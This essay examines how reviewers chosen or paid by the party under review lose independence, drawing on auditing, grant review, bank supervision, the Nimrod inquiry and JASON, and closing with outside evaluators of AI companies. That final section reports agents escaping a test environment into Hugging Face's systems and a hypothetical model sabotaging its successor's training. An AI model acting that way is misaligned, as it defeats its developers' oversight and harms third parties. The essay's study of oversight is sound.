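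American rules count a director as independent if she has no business or family ties to the company. Coles and colleagues found that a narrower measure, which counted only independent directors who joined the board before the chief executive took office, predicted good monitoring better. A director who joined later may owe her seat to the chief executive even if they have no financial ties. An AI safety group that lists its reviewers as independent because none is an employee or a grantee would be using the weaker kind of measure.

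The pattern could also reflect how good the chief executives are. The share of directors appointed under a chief executive rises with each year in office, and chief executives who last are often good at their jobs, so a board might sensibly watch them less and pay them more. Coles and colleagues adjusted for length of service, but that adjustment can't account for everything a board knows about its chief executive.

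### Why a reviewer close to the work may be worth having

Two papers on grant review show the drawbacks of the simplest response to these problems, which would be to exclude every reviewer whom the group knows or whose work resembles its own.

Li (2017), in *Expertise versus Bias in Evaluation*, studied grant review panels at the National Institutes of Health, the main American funder of medical research. She counted a reviewer as related to an applicant if the reviewer had cited the applicant's work. To separate reviewers' bias from their knowledge, she needed to measure the quality of both rejected and funded applications. She used the papers that applicants published on the proposed topic around the time of the review, too early for the grant to have paid for them.

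NIH panels have permanent members, who serve for years, and temporary ones, who are equally qualified but have less influence. Li used this difference to compare applicants who had the same number of related reviewers on the panel but a different number of permanent ones. An applicant with more permanent related reviewers was more likely to get a grant than an equally good applicant with fewer, which is evidence of bias. But the panel's scores also matched the quality of such applications more closely, because related reviewers, though kinder to everyone in their area, were better at telling strong applications from weak ones. On balance, the benefit of their knowledge slightly outweighed the harm from their bias, so barring them might have left the NIH funding worse research.

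Boudreau, Guinan and colleagues (2016), in *Looking Across and Looking Beyond the Knowledge Frontier*, seem at first to contradict her. They ran a real grant competition at an American university and randomly assigned evaluators to proposals, producing 2,130 evaluator-proposal pairs. Evaluators gave lower scores to proposals closer to their own expertise and to very novel ones. Boudreau and colleagues argue that private interests do not explain the pattern, and that evaluators probably see more of the problems in work they understand well.

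The two results are compatible if reviewers can be close to a proposal in two ways. In Li's data, related reviewers had found the applicant's work useful enough to cite. Boudreau's close evaluators knew the subject, but many may have had no sympathy with the applicant's approach. Theorists who know the mathematics behind an agenda but have never cited the group are close only in the second way. They can follow the argument without having already accepted it, which makes them the most promising reviewers for a closed group, though they may be scarce.

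Li's result also depends on how the NIH used its reviewers. A related reviewer argued in front of a panel on which she was outnumbered. Her bias moved the score a little, while the whole panel could hear what she knew. If a group invited only related reviewers, nobody would be there to discount the bias they shared.

### Analysts who lose access after bad news

The reviewers discussed so far could be kind simply because of who had chosen them. Stock analysts at brokerage firms forecast companies' profits and recommend buying or selling their shares. The companies don't hire these analysts, but the analysts rely on company managers for information, and managers can choose whose calls to return.

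Chen and Matsumoto (2006), in *Favorable versus Unfavorable Recommendations*, looked for signs that managers gave more information to analysts who praised their companies. Until 2000, an analyst's profit forecasts became more accurate, relative to those of other analysts, after she published a favourable recommendation, as they would if managers did this. The advantage disappeared after Regulation Fair Disclosure, an American rule introduced that year, stopped companies from giving material information privately to selected analysts.

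The change at that date makes the result more convincing. A skilled analyst might be both more accurate and more optimistic for reasons unrelated to managers, but the new rule would not have altered her skill. But the rule was not the only change, because it coincided with the end of a long stock-market boom and with scandals about analysts' conduct.

Besides withholding information, managers can penalise critical analysts by not letting them ask questions on the conference calls that follow earnings announcements. Mayew (2008), in *Evidence of Management Discrimination Among Analysts during Earnings Conference Calls*, found that analysts with more favourable current recommendations were more likely to ask a question. The transcripts leave out analysts who tried to ask a question and were not chosen, so some of the pattern may come from critical analysts having fewer questions. Still, the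 calls were public, and anyone could notice whom the managers ignored.

Westphal and Clement (2008), in *Sociopolitical Dynamics in Relations between Top Managers and Security Analysts*, surveyed analysts and executives about favours that executives did for analysts, such as introductions to other executives and help with personal or professional matters. Analysts who had received favours were less likely to downgrade a company after bad news. Those who downgraded it anyway tended to lose favours and personal access to its managers. Analysts who knew that this had happened to a colleague became less likely to issue a downgrade. The survey relied on what people were willing to admit, which probably made the effects look smaller. Analysts who already viewed a company positively may also have attracted more favours, though that does not explain why a colleague's punishment affected other analysts.

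This last finding means that dismissing one reviewer can raise the loss that others expect from speaking up. In the earlier example, a reviewer stood to lose 0.4 by speaking up if she thought candour raised her risk of dismissal by 10 percentage points, and 1.2 if she thought it raised the risk by 30 points. Suppose ten reviewers hold the lower estimate until the group drops one of them after a harsh report, and the other nine then adopt the higher estimate. The expected loss from speaking up triples for those nine, but a count of dismissals would include only the one reviewer who was dropped.

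The analysts had it easier in some ways than someone reviewing a closed group. They could still read the company's public accounts after managers stopped calling, while a reviewer cut off by a closed group has nothing left to review.

### Auditors' fees and years of service

An accounting firm that audits a company may also sell it consulting, such as tax advice or computer systems. Critics feared that a firm would go easy on a client to protect the consulting income, and in 2001 American companies began publishing what they paid their auditors for each service. The first studies of these fees conflicted. *The Relation between Auditors' Fees for Nonaudit Services and Earnings Management* (Frankel, Johnson and Nelson, 2002) found that companies that bought relatively more consulting from their auditor showed more signs of having adjusted their profits. *Do Nonaudit Services Compromise Auditor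 Independence?* (Ashbaugh, LaFond and Mayhew, 2003) used different measures and concluded that the finding depended on the research design.

DeFond, Raghunandan and Subramanyam (2002), in *Do Non-Audit Service Fees Impair Auditor Independence?*, used a measure closer to a reviewer's verdict. An auditor who doubts that a client can survive the coming year has to say so in a "going concern" opinion, which clients dread because it alarms lenders. Among companies in financial distress, they found no significant link between the auditor's willingness to issue this warning and its consulting fees, audit fees or total fees. They concluded that fear of lawsuits and a damaged reputation outweighed the gain from pleasing a client.

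This null result matters because going-concern opinions are public, and a captured auditor would have strong reason to avoid issuing one. It is evidence that large fees do not always stop auditors from issuing warnings. It is weaker evidence about confidential review, which would lack both protections that DeFond and colleagues credit. Shareholders sue auditors when a company fails without warning, but nobody is likely to sue a reviewer who called a weak research agenda promising.

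The company under audit hired and paid every auditor in the comparison. If that arrangement softened all their opinions equally, comparing auditors with large and small consulting fees would not detect it. The Gujarat experiment could detect such a common effect because half the plants had no say over their auditor. Companies also choose how much consulting to buy, which could distort the comparison. A company in trouble may cut its consulting bill just when a warning becomes likely, and an auditor who has worked on a client's computer systems may know more about its problems.

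Like a close reviewer, an auditor who has served a client for a long time knows it better but also has more to lose. Carcello and Nagy (2004), in *Audit Firm Tenure and Fraudulent Financial Reporting*, found that fraud was more likely in the first three years of an auditor's work for a company, and found no sign that it became more likely after many years. This seems to be evidence against forcing companies to change auditors, though companies with something to hide may change auditors more often, which would leave an unusual number of honest clients in long relationships.

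*Does Mandatory Rotation of Audit Partners Improve Audit Quality?* (Lennox, Wu and Zhang, 2014) avoided part of this problem by studying mandatory changes of audit partner. In China, the individual partner in charge of an audit must hand it over after a fixed number of years. The study used data on corrections that auditors required before a company published its accounts. Auditors required more corrections in the departing partner's last year and in the new partner's first.

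The extra corrections in the first year are what a new partner's fresh look should produce. Those in the last year need a different explanation, because the partner knew the client as well as ever but no longer had a future with it. DeAngelo's argument predicts these corrections, but the partner also knew that a colleague would soon read her files, which works like a back-check, and the data do not separate the two effects. Either way, the accounting firm kept the client, so audits improved even though the firm still had an interest in the fees.

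If a closed research group appointed a reviewer for a fixed term that it could not extend, the reviewer would write at least one report with nothing at stake.

### Consultants who advise on executives' pay

Boards often hire consultants to advise on the chief executive's pay. Some of these consultants also sell the company larger services, such as running its pension scheme, and the managers who buy those services are the people whose pay the consultant is assessing. Murphy and Sandino (2010), in *Executive pay and "independent" compensation consultants*, found that chief executives in both the United States and Canada earned more when the pay consultant also sold the company other services. In Canada, where companies disclosed the amounts, pay was higher when the fees for other services were large relative to the fee for pay advice.

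Cadman, Carter and Hillegeist (2010), in *The incentives of compensation consultants and CEO pay*, studied almost the same question in 755 large American companies but found that clients of the consultants with the most to gain from other business did not pay their chief executives more or tie pay less closely to performance. Both papers appeared in the same journal that year. At the time, American companies had to name their consultants but not say what they paid them, so both teams inferred the strength of the conflict from which consultant a company used and what it chose to disclose.

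Murphy and Sandino also found, unexpectedly, that pay in American companies was higher when consultants worked for the board than when they worked for the managers. If consultants favored whoever hired them, pay should have been higher when they worked for the managers. One possible reason is that a board planning a generous award has more need of an outside expert to justify it. The planned award would then be the reason for hiring the consultant, rather than a result of the consultant's advice. The same reasoning weakens the rest of the evidence. Large and complicated companies pay their chief executives more and buy more consulting of every kind, and researchers can adjust for size more easily than for complexity.

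In 2009 the American securities regulator began requiring companies to disclose what they paid consultants for advice on pay and for other work. Companies then had to decide whether to keep an arrangement that would look bad once disclosed, and Chu, Faasse and Rau (2018), in *Do Compensation Consultants Enable Higher CEO Pay?*, used that decision to infer why they had hired the consultant. They argue that the rule separated companies that used consultants to set pay well from those that used them to raise the chief executive's pay. An average over both kinds of company would hide the difference, which may be one reason why the 2010 papers disagreed.

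Disclosure had more effect here than it did for Cain's students, because the party that had arranged the conflict was also accountable for it. A company that did not want to publish the fees could change its consultant. Research groups could face a similar choice if a funder asked them to list everything they provide to each reviewer, including data, travel and introductions, and they might then drop some of the benefits or some of the reviewers.

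### Reviews that nobody commissioned

All these records contain only completed reviews that someone requested. Schroter and colleagues began with 1,471 papers whose authors had suggested a reviewer but could use only 329, mostly because the journals had not obtained completed reviews from both an author-suggested and an editor-chosen reviewer. At PLOS ONE, author-suggested reviewers declined invitations more often than other reviewers did. If people who disliked a paper were more likely to decline, this would explain part of why author-suggested reviewers were more favorable, and no adjustment to the completed reviews could recover the opinions of those who declined.

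Audit records have the same kind of gap, because they don't show what opinion a company would have received if it had made the opposite decision about changing auditors. Lennox (2000), in *Do companies successfully engage in opinion-shopping?*, estimated those missing opinions for British companies and found that the companies' actual decisions got them better ones. A simple count suggests that shopping fails, since companies that change auditors after a bad opinion often get another, but a company can still gain if the old auditor's opinion would have been worse.

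The average published opinion of a company can rise because analysts who think poorly of it stop covering it. McNichols and O'Brien (1997), in *Self-Selection and Analyst Coverage*, found that analysts tended to start covering companies they thought well of and stop covering those they did not. This can happen without outside pressure, since an analyst with a low opinion of a company may find covering it a poor use of her time.

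The PLOS ONE records offer rare evidence about critics kept out of review, because authors could also name people they did not want as reviewers. They did so for 24 per cent of the papers, and editors almost always complied. For 42 papers, Acuna and colleagues could compare an unwanted reviewer with one the editor had chosen. The unwanted reviewers scored the same paper 0.80 of a step lower, a gap more than three times as large as the one between authors' nominees and editors' choices. Authors seem to be better at identifying harsh reviewers than favourable ones. Some of the unwanted reviewers may have been rivals with a grudge, in which case the editors were right to leave them out.

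The Swiss foundation stopped applicants from nominating reviewers but still lets them name people to exclude. In the earlier example of an agenda that deserves a 4, suppose the funder picks one reviewer at random from ten qualified people. Letting the group first exclude the three it knows to be harshest would raise the agenda's chance of passing from 24 to about 33 per cent, roughly what authors gain by suggesting reviewers. The funder could still point to a random draw, even though the group had removed its harshest critics from the pool.

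## Inquiries and histories of confidential review

Journal and company records show that verdicts tend to favour whoever picked the reviewer, but they seldom show what the reviewer first wrote or who asked her to change it. Investigators who can read drafts and question witnesses can find this out, so their reports are the best evidence of how a reviewer comes to soften a verdict.

Inquiries are poor evidence of how often reviewers soften confidential reviews, because investigators usually open the files only after something has gone wrong. Suppose reviewers soften 50 out of every 1,000 reviews, and a disaster follows one in ten of the softened reviews and one in a hundred of the others. Inquiries would then examine about 15 disasters, 5 of which followed a softened review. Anyone who read only the inquiries would think reviewers softened about a third of reviews, when the true figure was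 one in twenty. Investigators also know the outcome, which can make a warning in the file look clearer than it did to the people who first read it.

### The adviser who signed without reading

On 2 September 2006 a Royal Air Force Nimrod, a reconnaissance aircraft, caught fire over Afghanistan and exploded, killing all 14 people on board. Leaking fuel had touched a very hot pipe where the crew could not reach. The British defence secretary asked a barrister, Charles Haddon-Cave, to investigate. His report, *The Nimrod Review* (2009), blamed much of the failure on a document that should have identified the danger years earlier.

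The document was the aircraft's safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe for a particular use. Its value, like that of a research agenda, depends on whether its argument holds. BAE Systems, the manufacturer, carried out the first two phases between 2001 and 2005, and a project team at the Ministry of Defence (MOD) carried out the third. QinetiQ, a defence technology company, was the independent adviser.

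BAE left 40 per cent of the hazards "Open" and 30 per cent "Unclassified", including the fire hazard that later destroyed the aircraft. According to the review's executive summary, which appears in Parallel Project Training's *Haddon Cave Report Into The Loss Of RAF Nimrod Xv230*, BAE staff gave the impression at handover meetings in 2004 that they had finished the job, and deliberately did not disclose how much work remained. QinetiQ was well placed to notice, but it sent an inadequately briefed representative to the critical meeting, asked no intelligent questions there, and signed off BAE's work without reading any of the reports. The MOD team then rated the fire hazard "Tolerable".

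Haddon-Cave criticised two QinetiQ managers by name. According to The Independent's *10 named and shamed over Nimrod crash*, one had signed off BAE's reports without reading them, or had approved the signing. The other was responsible for making sure that QinetiQ did not endorse anything it should not.

He called the company's approach "fundamentally lax and compliant". Of these two faults, only compliance suggests capture. QinetiQ had reasons to comply. It had been part of the MOD until the government privatised it. The ministry still held 19 per cent of the shares after the sale and provided some 57 per cent of the company's revenue in 2006, mostly without competition, according to findings by Britain's National Audit Office quoted in The Register (2007). *The Privatization of Qinetiq*, from the British defence think tank RUSI, asked whether a commercial company could go on giving independent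 advice and be seen to do so. In DeAngelo's terms, an adviser that gets so much of its income from one client has little reputation elsewhere to lose by pleasing it.

QinetiQ's customer was the MOD team that would rely on the work under review, not BAE, which had written most of it. This resembles the remedy that Mayhew and Pike tested in experimental markets, where investors hired the auditor. But letting the reader hire the reviewer is a safeguard only if the reader wants to hear about problems, and the MOD team had its own reasons to want the safety case finished. Haddon-Cave thought its leader was more interested in "trumpeting" the first such review of an old aircraft than in checking that the contents were correct.

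Laxness, rather than a wish to please, could explain much of the failure. Almost everyone involved assumed that the Nimrod was "safe anyway" because it had flown for 30 years. As Che and Kartik's model would predict, people who are sure that an aircraft is safe may see little point in reading several volumes to confirm it. There was also muddle, as QinetiQ never clarified its role and the MOD team failed to appoint the independent safety adviser who should have audited the safety case. The independent review failed completely, but the case isn't a clear example of capture.

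Haddon-Cave proposed renaming safety cases "Risk Cases". Human Factors 101's *A failure of leadership, culture and priorities* explains that the Nimrod team set out to show from old documents that the aircraft was safe, when it should have been looking for gaps. The wording of a reviewer's task can matter for research agendas too, because a reviewer asked whether an agenda is sound can simply say yes, while one asked how it would fail has to produce something. In a speech to the oil and gas industry, *Leadership & Culture, Principles & Professionalism, Simplicity & Safety*, Haddon-Cave (2013) criticised a culture that rewarded conformity over awkward questions, and warned of the false comfort of consensus.

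Haddon-Cave's own inquiry complicates the argument about hand-picked reviewers. The defence secretary commissioned it and its small team included military staff, yet it criticised ten people by name, five of them from the MOD, including two four-star officers. A reviewed party can therefore appoint its reviewer and still get a severe report. It probably helped that Haddon-Cave was a barrister and not a defence contractor, that the report went to Parliament, and that the 14 deaths were public knowledge. In December 2009 the MOD accepted 80 of the 84 recommendations in *Nimrod Review* (Haddon-Cave, 2009), including one for a new independent authority for military airworthiness.

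QinetiQ said it would try to learn from the report. Its board then appointed a retired High Court judge to oversee the company's own investigation and report to the board, according to *Sir Robert Nelson to head independent review for QinetiQ*. QinetiQ, which had been criticised for weak independent advice, had therefore chosen its own independent adviser, though a retired judge has less to gain from future work than QinetiQ had.

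### What two consulting firms took out of their reports

When an American bank regulator suspects that a bank has broken the rules on money laundering or sanctions, the bank often chooses and pays a consulting firm to examine its records and write a report for the regulator. Two settlements in New York show how banks changed such reports before the regulator saw them.

In 2007, the Bank of Tokyo-Mitsubishi UFJ began investigating payments it had handled for countries under American sanctions, including Iran and Sudan. The consulting firm PricewaterhouseCoopers (PwC) reviewed the payments. In its first draft, PwC quoted a passage from a bank manual that gave staff "special instructions" meant to keep transactions with sanctioned countries from attracting attention. Under pressure from the bank, PwC deleted the passage from the version it sent to regulators, Business Standard reported.

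A second change went further. The bank asked PwC to remove a statement that, if the firm had known about the instructions, it would have used a different approach and recommended a forensic review of the bank's transfers at the outset. Posner (2014), a lawyer who summarised the settlement, describes the replacement as "virtually dictated by the Bank's counsel". The new text said that the instructions would not have affected the completeness of the data and that PwC's method was appropriate. The firm also deleted or weakened several other statements.

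Few records allow such a clean comparison, because the reviewer, the evidence and the question were the same in both versions, and the client objected in between. A lenient reviewer can't explain the changes, because the draft was not lenient. Unlike the agents in Moore's experiments, who sincerely believed their slanted valuations, the consultants had written down one opinion and then put their firm's name to its opposite.

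In Gujarat, pollution fell when a regulator with the power to punish received accurate audits. New York's regulators also had that power, but the report they received described its method as appropriate, and a careful reader had no obvious reason to doubt this. Sending a report to an independent reader is of limited use if the party under review can edit it first.

In August 2014 PwC agreed to pay $25 million over changes to a report on money laundering at Bank of Tokyo Mitsubishi. For 24 months its advisory unit could not take new work as an independent consultant that required approval from New York's Department of Financial Services, according to Business Insurance's *PwC settles with New York regulator*. Benjamin Lawsky, who ran the department, accused the bank's executives of pressing a consultant to "whitewash" a supposedly objective report, in a statement quoted in Bloomberg's *PwC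 Fined $25 Million for Altering Bank Money Laundering Report*. PwC answered that the matter concerned a single engagement, completed more than six years earlier. The bank had already paid $250 million over the underlying transactions. DW's *Bank of Tokyo Mitsubishi fine* (2014) reports that in November it agreed to pay another $315 million for its part in changing the report.

The other settlement, in June 2013, concerned work that Deloitte's financial advisory unit did for the New York branch of Standard Chartered, a British bank, in 2004 and 2005. The department found that Deloitte had dropped a recommendation from its final report, mainly because the bank objected. The recommendation explained how banks could manipulate certain payment messages to evade money-laundering controls. Deloitte had also broken state law and its own policies by giving Standard Chartered confidential information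 from other client banks, according to Associated Press' *NY regulators fault Deloitte's bank consulting* (2013).

Investigators found no evidence that Deloitte had helped the bank launder money, but they faulted it for a lack of autonomy, which is close to a charge of capture. Deloitte agreed to pay $10 million and take on no new consulting work at state-regulated banks for a year. According to the Associated Press' *Regulators say Deloitte unit agrees to 1-year ban* (2013), the firm said it had entered the agreement voluntarily and would help the regulator establish better practices for the industry.

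These accounts come from negotiated settlements, and no court tested them. Lawsky had announced a campaign to reform the consulting industry, so he had a reason to present the firms' conduct harshly, and the firms may have settled partly to keep the regulator's goodwill. But the specific changes would be hard to invent, since whether a draft contained a paragraph is a matter of fact. The settlements can't show whether these were two bad reports among many good ones. The statistics on pay consultants, who face a similar conflict, are mixed.

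To address the deletions, Deloitte's agreement required the firm to record every recommendation that a bank declined to adopt and to meet the regulator every month, according to Better Markets' *Deloitte Pays New York $10 Million Penalty, Halts Service* (2013). A funder could similarly ask a research group's reviewer for her first draft along with the final report. Such a rule would have exposed what PwC did, but it would be less useful once reviewers learned to expect it. A reviewer who knows that the client will object to a recommendation can leave it out of the first draft or raise it by telephone.

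### Supervisors who work inside the bank

The consultants gave way to a client who paid them, but bank supervisors have no such client. The Federal Reserve, the American central bank, stationed teams of its own staff at the largest banks, where they could attend meetings and ask for documents. The banks could neither hire nor dismiss them. If only fees and appointments caused capture, these supervisors should have been safe from it.

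In 2009 William Dudley, the new president of the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, asked David Beim, a finance professor at Columbia University, to find out why its supervisors had missed so much before the financial crisis. Beim interviewed staff, read internal material, and wrote a confidential *Report on Systemic Risk and Bank Supervision*. He wrote that staff deferred excessively to the banks, were slow to voice disagreement, and kept looking for consensus. One person told him that capture had set in within three weeks of their starting the job. The public learned of the report only in 2011, when the official commission on the financial crisis released it.

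Beim's evidence is mostly interviews, and people explaining a disaster may prefer to blame their institution's culture rather than their own judgement. But the staff are unlikely to have invented their criticisms, because they were criticising their own institution to an outsider its president had appointed. Much of the deference Beim described was towards superiors inside the Fed. A junior examiner who waits to hear her boss's view before speaking can help a bank even if she was never friendly to it.

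Beim recommended hiring specialists who would speak up, and encouraging them to do so. Carmen Segarra, a lawyer with compliance experience, joined the New York Fed in October 2011 as part of a new group of specialist examiners and examined Goldman Sachs. She concluded that Goldman had no firm-wide policy on conflicts of interest that met the Fed's guidance. Her superiors thought this went too far and pressed her to change the finding. She refused, and the New York Fed dismissed her in May 2012.

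Segarra sued in 2013, arguing that the Fed had punished her for her finding. A federal judge dismissed the case in 2014 because the guidance she relied on was not a law or regulation of the kind the whistleblower statute covered. The ruling did not settle whether the Fed had fired her for her opinion. The New York Fed categorically rejected her allegations and said it based such decisions on performance. Goldman maintained that it had policies on conflicts. Her superiors may have had good reason to think she was wrong, since a new examiner can mistake a weak policy for no policy, which is a real problem for her team.

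She had also secretly recorded about 46 hours of conversations, and in September 2014 the news organisation ProPublica and the radio programme *This American Life* published parts of them. In one meeting the team discussed a deal between Goldman and the Spanish bank Santander that a senior supervisor had called legal but "shady". After the supervisors had asked Goldman about the deal, one of them suggested reassuring Goldman that their questions weren't a criticism, so as not to discourage it from disclosing such things in future.

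That remark shows access dependence in almost pure form. The supervisor wanted information to do his job, not a personal benefit, and he thought he would get less of it if the bank found his team unpleasant. The Fed could legally demand documents, but an examiner who doesn't know what to ask for relies on the bank to volunteer the information. The recordings come from one team at one bank, and journalists chose which parts to broadcast, so the recordings can't show that such reasoning was typical.

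Dudley defended his staff before a Senate subcommittee that November. He compared a supervisor to a fire warden who makes sure a building is safe, rather than a police officer looking for crimes. The comparison has some force, since a supervisor who treats every conversation as an investigation will probably learn less. But it also supports the criticism, because a fire warden who needs the owner's cooperation has to decide how much of it to risk by making an unwelcome report. The Federal Reserve's board announced its own review of whether examiners' differing opinions were reaching senior officials.

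Regulators usually deal with familiarity through rotation, moving the lead examiner to another bank after a few years, often five. This ends friendships and makes it harder for a bank to build up favours with one person. It also loses knowledge, because an examiner can take years to understand a large bank. But if capture can set in within three weeks, a five-year limit comes far too late. The new examiner also joins a team with its own habits and reports to the same boss. The extra corrections that Chinese audit partners required in their final year suggest that rotation does more for people who can act on their own judgement. The next section discusses Anthropic's comparison of embedded evaluators with bank supervisors, which should be judged against this record.

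### JASON and the power to choose members

In each of these cases, the reviewer lost independence in private. JASON, a panel of American scientists that has advised the government on defence since 1960, had an open dispute over its independence. Its members, mostly university professors, hold security clearances and spend part of each summer working on technical questions from government agencies. Many of their reports are classified. From the beginning, existing members had chosen new ones.

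The Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), the Pentagon's research agency, was one of JASON's main sponsors and handled the other sponsors' money. In 2002 it wanted JASON to accept three new members chosen by DARPA. JASON refused, and DARPA ended the arrangement. Ann Finkbeiner describes the dispute in her history *The Jasons* (2006). After several months of negotiation and a letter from a sympathetic congressman, a more senior Pentagon office, the Director of Defense Research and Engineering, took over as sponsor.

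Three members out of several dozen would not have given DARPA control of JASON's conclusions. But small groups write the reports, and one well-placed member can influence which questions such a group takes seriously. Letting DARPA add members would also have set a precedent for it to add more later, and existing members would have known that DARPA's approval had brought in their new colleagues.

JASON could refuse because other parts of the government wanted its advice. It faced losing the sponsor that channeled all its funding, and survived by finding another that wanted candid reports. It needed the same luck in 2019, when the Pentagon let its contract lapse and the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the agency in charge of nuclear weapons, stepped in.

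In 2006, between those disputes, JASON reviewed how long plutonium cores last in nuclear weapons before ageing makes them unreliable, and concluded that most types would last at least a century. The NNSA had commissioned the review while it was arguing for new warheads and more capacity to make cores. The conclusion weakened its case, but it released an unclassified summary. The report suggests that JASON's independence mattered, because a captured panel would have found it hard to write, though one unwelcome report doesn't prove that a panel is always candid.

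Letting reviewers choose their successors has drawbacks too. Members tend to recruit people they already respect, and JASON consisted largely of physicists for many years. A mistaken premise that physicists share could last through several generations of members without any sponsor interfering. The sponsors also chose which questions to ask, and the government could keep out anyone the members wanted by denying the clearance needed to join.

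### Team B and critics chosen for disagreeing

An obvious remedy for the danger of friendly reviewers is to choose hostile ones, as the Central Intelligence Agency (CIA) did in 1976. Members of a presidential advisory board on intelligence believed that the agency's annual estimates played down the Soviet Union's military strength. George H. W. Bush, then the CIA's director, agreed to an experiment in which panels of outsiders would write competing assessments using the same secret material as the agency's analysts. Two panels took technical questions, Soviet air defence and the accuracy of Soviet missiles. The third, which people usually mean by Team B, took Soviet objectives.

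Richard Pipes, a Harvard historian of Russia, led Team B. The team openly stated in its report that its members had been deliberately picked for taking "a more somber view" of the Soviet threat than the intelligence agencies did. Its conclusions were also more sombre: the Soviet Union was seeking superiority and believed it could fight and win a nuclear war.

Team B considered whether the Soviet navy had a system for finding submarines without listening for them. It had no evidence that such a system was in service, which puzzled it because it thought the Soviets should have had one by then. It suggested that the lack of evidence might mean they had already deployed one. A critic who reasons like this will object whatever she reads, so her objections are no more informative than a friend's praise.

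Harsh critics can mislead even when they respond to evidence. In the earlier scoring model, the harshest of five sincere candidates is as likely to fail an agenda that deserves a 6 as the most lenient is to pass one that deserves a 4.

Team B expected the Soviets to have about 500 of their new Backfire bombers by early 1984. They had about 235, as Anne Hessing Cahn reported in her 1993 article *Team B: The Trillion-Dollar Experiment*. An internal review in 1989 found that the CIA had also overestimated the pace at which Soviet forces were modernising in every year from 1974 to 1986. So the hostile panel had pushed estimates that were already too high even higher.

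Pipes defended the exercise for the rest of his life. He argued that CIA analysts had assumed Soviet leaders thought about nuclear war as Americans did, and that only outsiders could have pointed this out. That is a fair description of what an outside critic is for, and bomber numbers can't disprove it. The Senate intelligence committee, which examined the episode in 1978, saw value in competing analysis but objected that the panel represented only one segment of informed opinion.

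The contest was also uneven because Team B's members were senior and practised in argument, while many of the CIA's analysts were young. One CIA official compared their meeting to a school football team facing professionals. Team B's conclusions also reached the newspapers while the evidence remained secret, so readers had no means of judging them. A funder that commissioned a hostile secret review of a research agenda and let out only the verdict would put the research group in the same position as the CIA.

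None of this makes sceptics worse reviewers than friends. The CIA needed somebody to attack its assumptions, and a panel satisfied with its estimates would have been useless for that. But the organisers already knew what Team B thought, so a reader could learn little from its overall conclusion and had to weigh each of its arguments. If they had chosen some critics who thought the estimates too high and some who thought them too low, any point both sides agreed on would have been stronger evidence.

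### Los Alamos and Livermore

The United States designs the nuclear parts of its weapons at two laboratories, Los Alamos in New Mexico and Lawrence Livermore in California. The government opened Livermore in 1952, partly because the physicist Edward Teller and his allies thought Los Alamos was moving too slowly on the hydrogen bomb. Each laboratory has since reviewed the other's designs. Few people outside the two laboratories could review them, because the work takes years to learn and is among the most secret in the country.

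These reviews have mattered more since 1992, when the United States stopped explosive nuclear tests. Until then, a test in Nevada could reveal a designer's mistake. Now each laboratory has to decide from computer models, old test data and experiments on components whether an ageing weapon would still work, and the directors report to the government every year. Assessing a weapon has become more like assessing a research agenda, because reviewers have to rely on judgement without a decisive test.

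A committee of the US National Academies, which advise the government on science, assessed the system in *Peer Review and Design Competition in the NNSA National Security Laboratories* (2015) and judged that review between the two laboratories was healthy. It was less satisfied with competition, because the laboratories had rarely competed to design a weapon since the Cold War, and it recommended a full design competition, up to and including building prototypes. On this view, people lose the skill of reviewing a rival's work if they never have to produce an alternative.

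The arrangement avoids several of the failures described above. Neither laboratory chooses its reviewer, since each has only one rival, and neither pays the other for the review. The reviewers have their own data and computer programs, so they don't need the people under review to introduce them to the subject. They also earn standing in their own laboratory by finding a flaw that the other side missed.

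Livermore and Los Alamos review each other's work, so each has a reason to go easy on the other. Both also depend on the government's confidence in the weapons and in the methods they share. Rivalry could instead make them too harsh, which may be why local reviewers scored local applicants lower in the Swiss grant records. The Academies' committee could examine how the laboratories carried out their reviews, but without nuclear tests it could not check whether the reviewers' conclusions were correct.

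Two closed AI safety groups could exchange research agendas on similar terms, giving each a reader who understood the problem but had not accepted that group's answer. However, the federal government owns both Los Alamos and Livermore and can order them to open their files to each other. Private groups would have to agree to the exchange, and either could end it after a harsh review.

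## Who picks, pays and can silence outside reviewers of AI companies

Los Alamos and Livermore review each other's weapons because the government owns both laboratories and can order them to. The companies that build the most advanced AI models have no common owner, and each has largely decided for itself which outsiders to admit and what they may publish. OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, and Anthropic, which makes Claude, have made many of these terms public.

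Until recently, an AI company that wanted an outside opinion usually gave a testing organisation access to a nearly finished model shortly before release. Apollo Research, which tests whether AI models deceive their developers, argues in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) that this is too late, because companies use new models internally long before releasing them. During that period, a model working against its developer could do harm, for example by interfering with the training of its successor. The risk also depends on things an outside tester never sees, such as whether the company's monitoring covers every use of the model.

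In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing in a cybersecurity exercise left their test environment and got into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Apollo argues that testing a final version could not have caught this, because the problem arose much earlier. Apollo had an interest in that conclusion because it was preparing to work inside AI companies, but the point about timing holds regardless.

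On 12 September 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, pledged to admit embedded evaluators, outside assessors who work inside a company with access close to an employee's. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, also promised evaluators "employee-like access". By December the two companies had agreed to very different terms with their evaluators.

### What OpenAI's testers sign

Before those pledges, outside testers accepted the contract terms that OpenAI excerpts in *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025). A tester may use the results for non-commercial research, but must submit every publication to the company for written approval and may not reveal OpenAI's confidential information. This includes the contract's terms and anything the tester discovers using a model that isn't yet public.

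Suppose a tester finds, three weeks before a release, that a model gives dangerous help. Under these terms, she can't warn the public without OpenAI's permission. If OpenAI refuses, she also can't disclose the clause that keeps her from speaking. Other excerpts are milder. One lets researchers publish non-commercial work based on the public version of the technology, and ends most confidentiality duties after two years, except for trade secrets.

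OpenAI says it reviews publications to protect confidential material and ensure accuracy, and several testers have published reports after such a review. Checking for errors can help readers, since a tester may misunderstand a system after only a few weeks with it. But it also lets the company decide whether an unwelcome sentence is accurate, and readers never see the sentences it rejects. PwC's draft report on the Bank of Tokyo-Mitsubishi UFJ showed how much a report can change when the client has a say before publication.

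METR (2026) gives an example of the terms in use. METR, a California nonprofit that tests advanced AI models, published an evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June. The post opened with a note that METR had signed a standard non-disclosure agreement and that OpenAI's communications and legal team had to review and approve the text. Lawyers can check for trade secrets, but a communications team's job is usually to look after the company's image. Readers can't tell whether the team did more than pass the text to the right people, though METR's note at least told them about the review.

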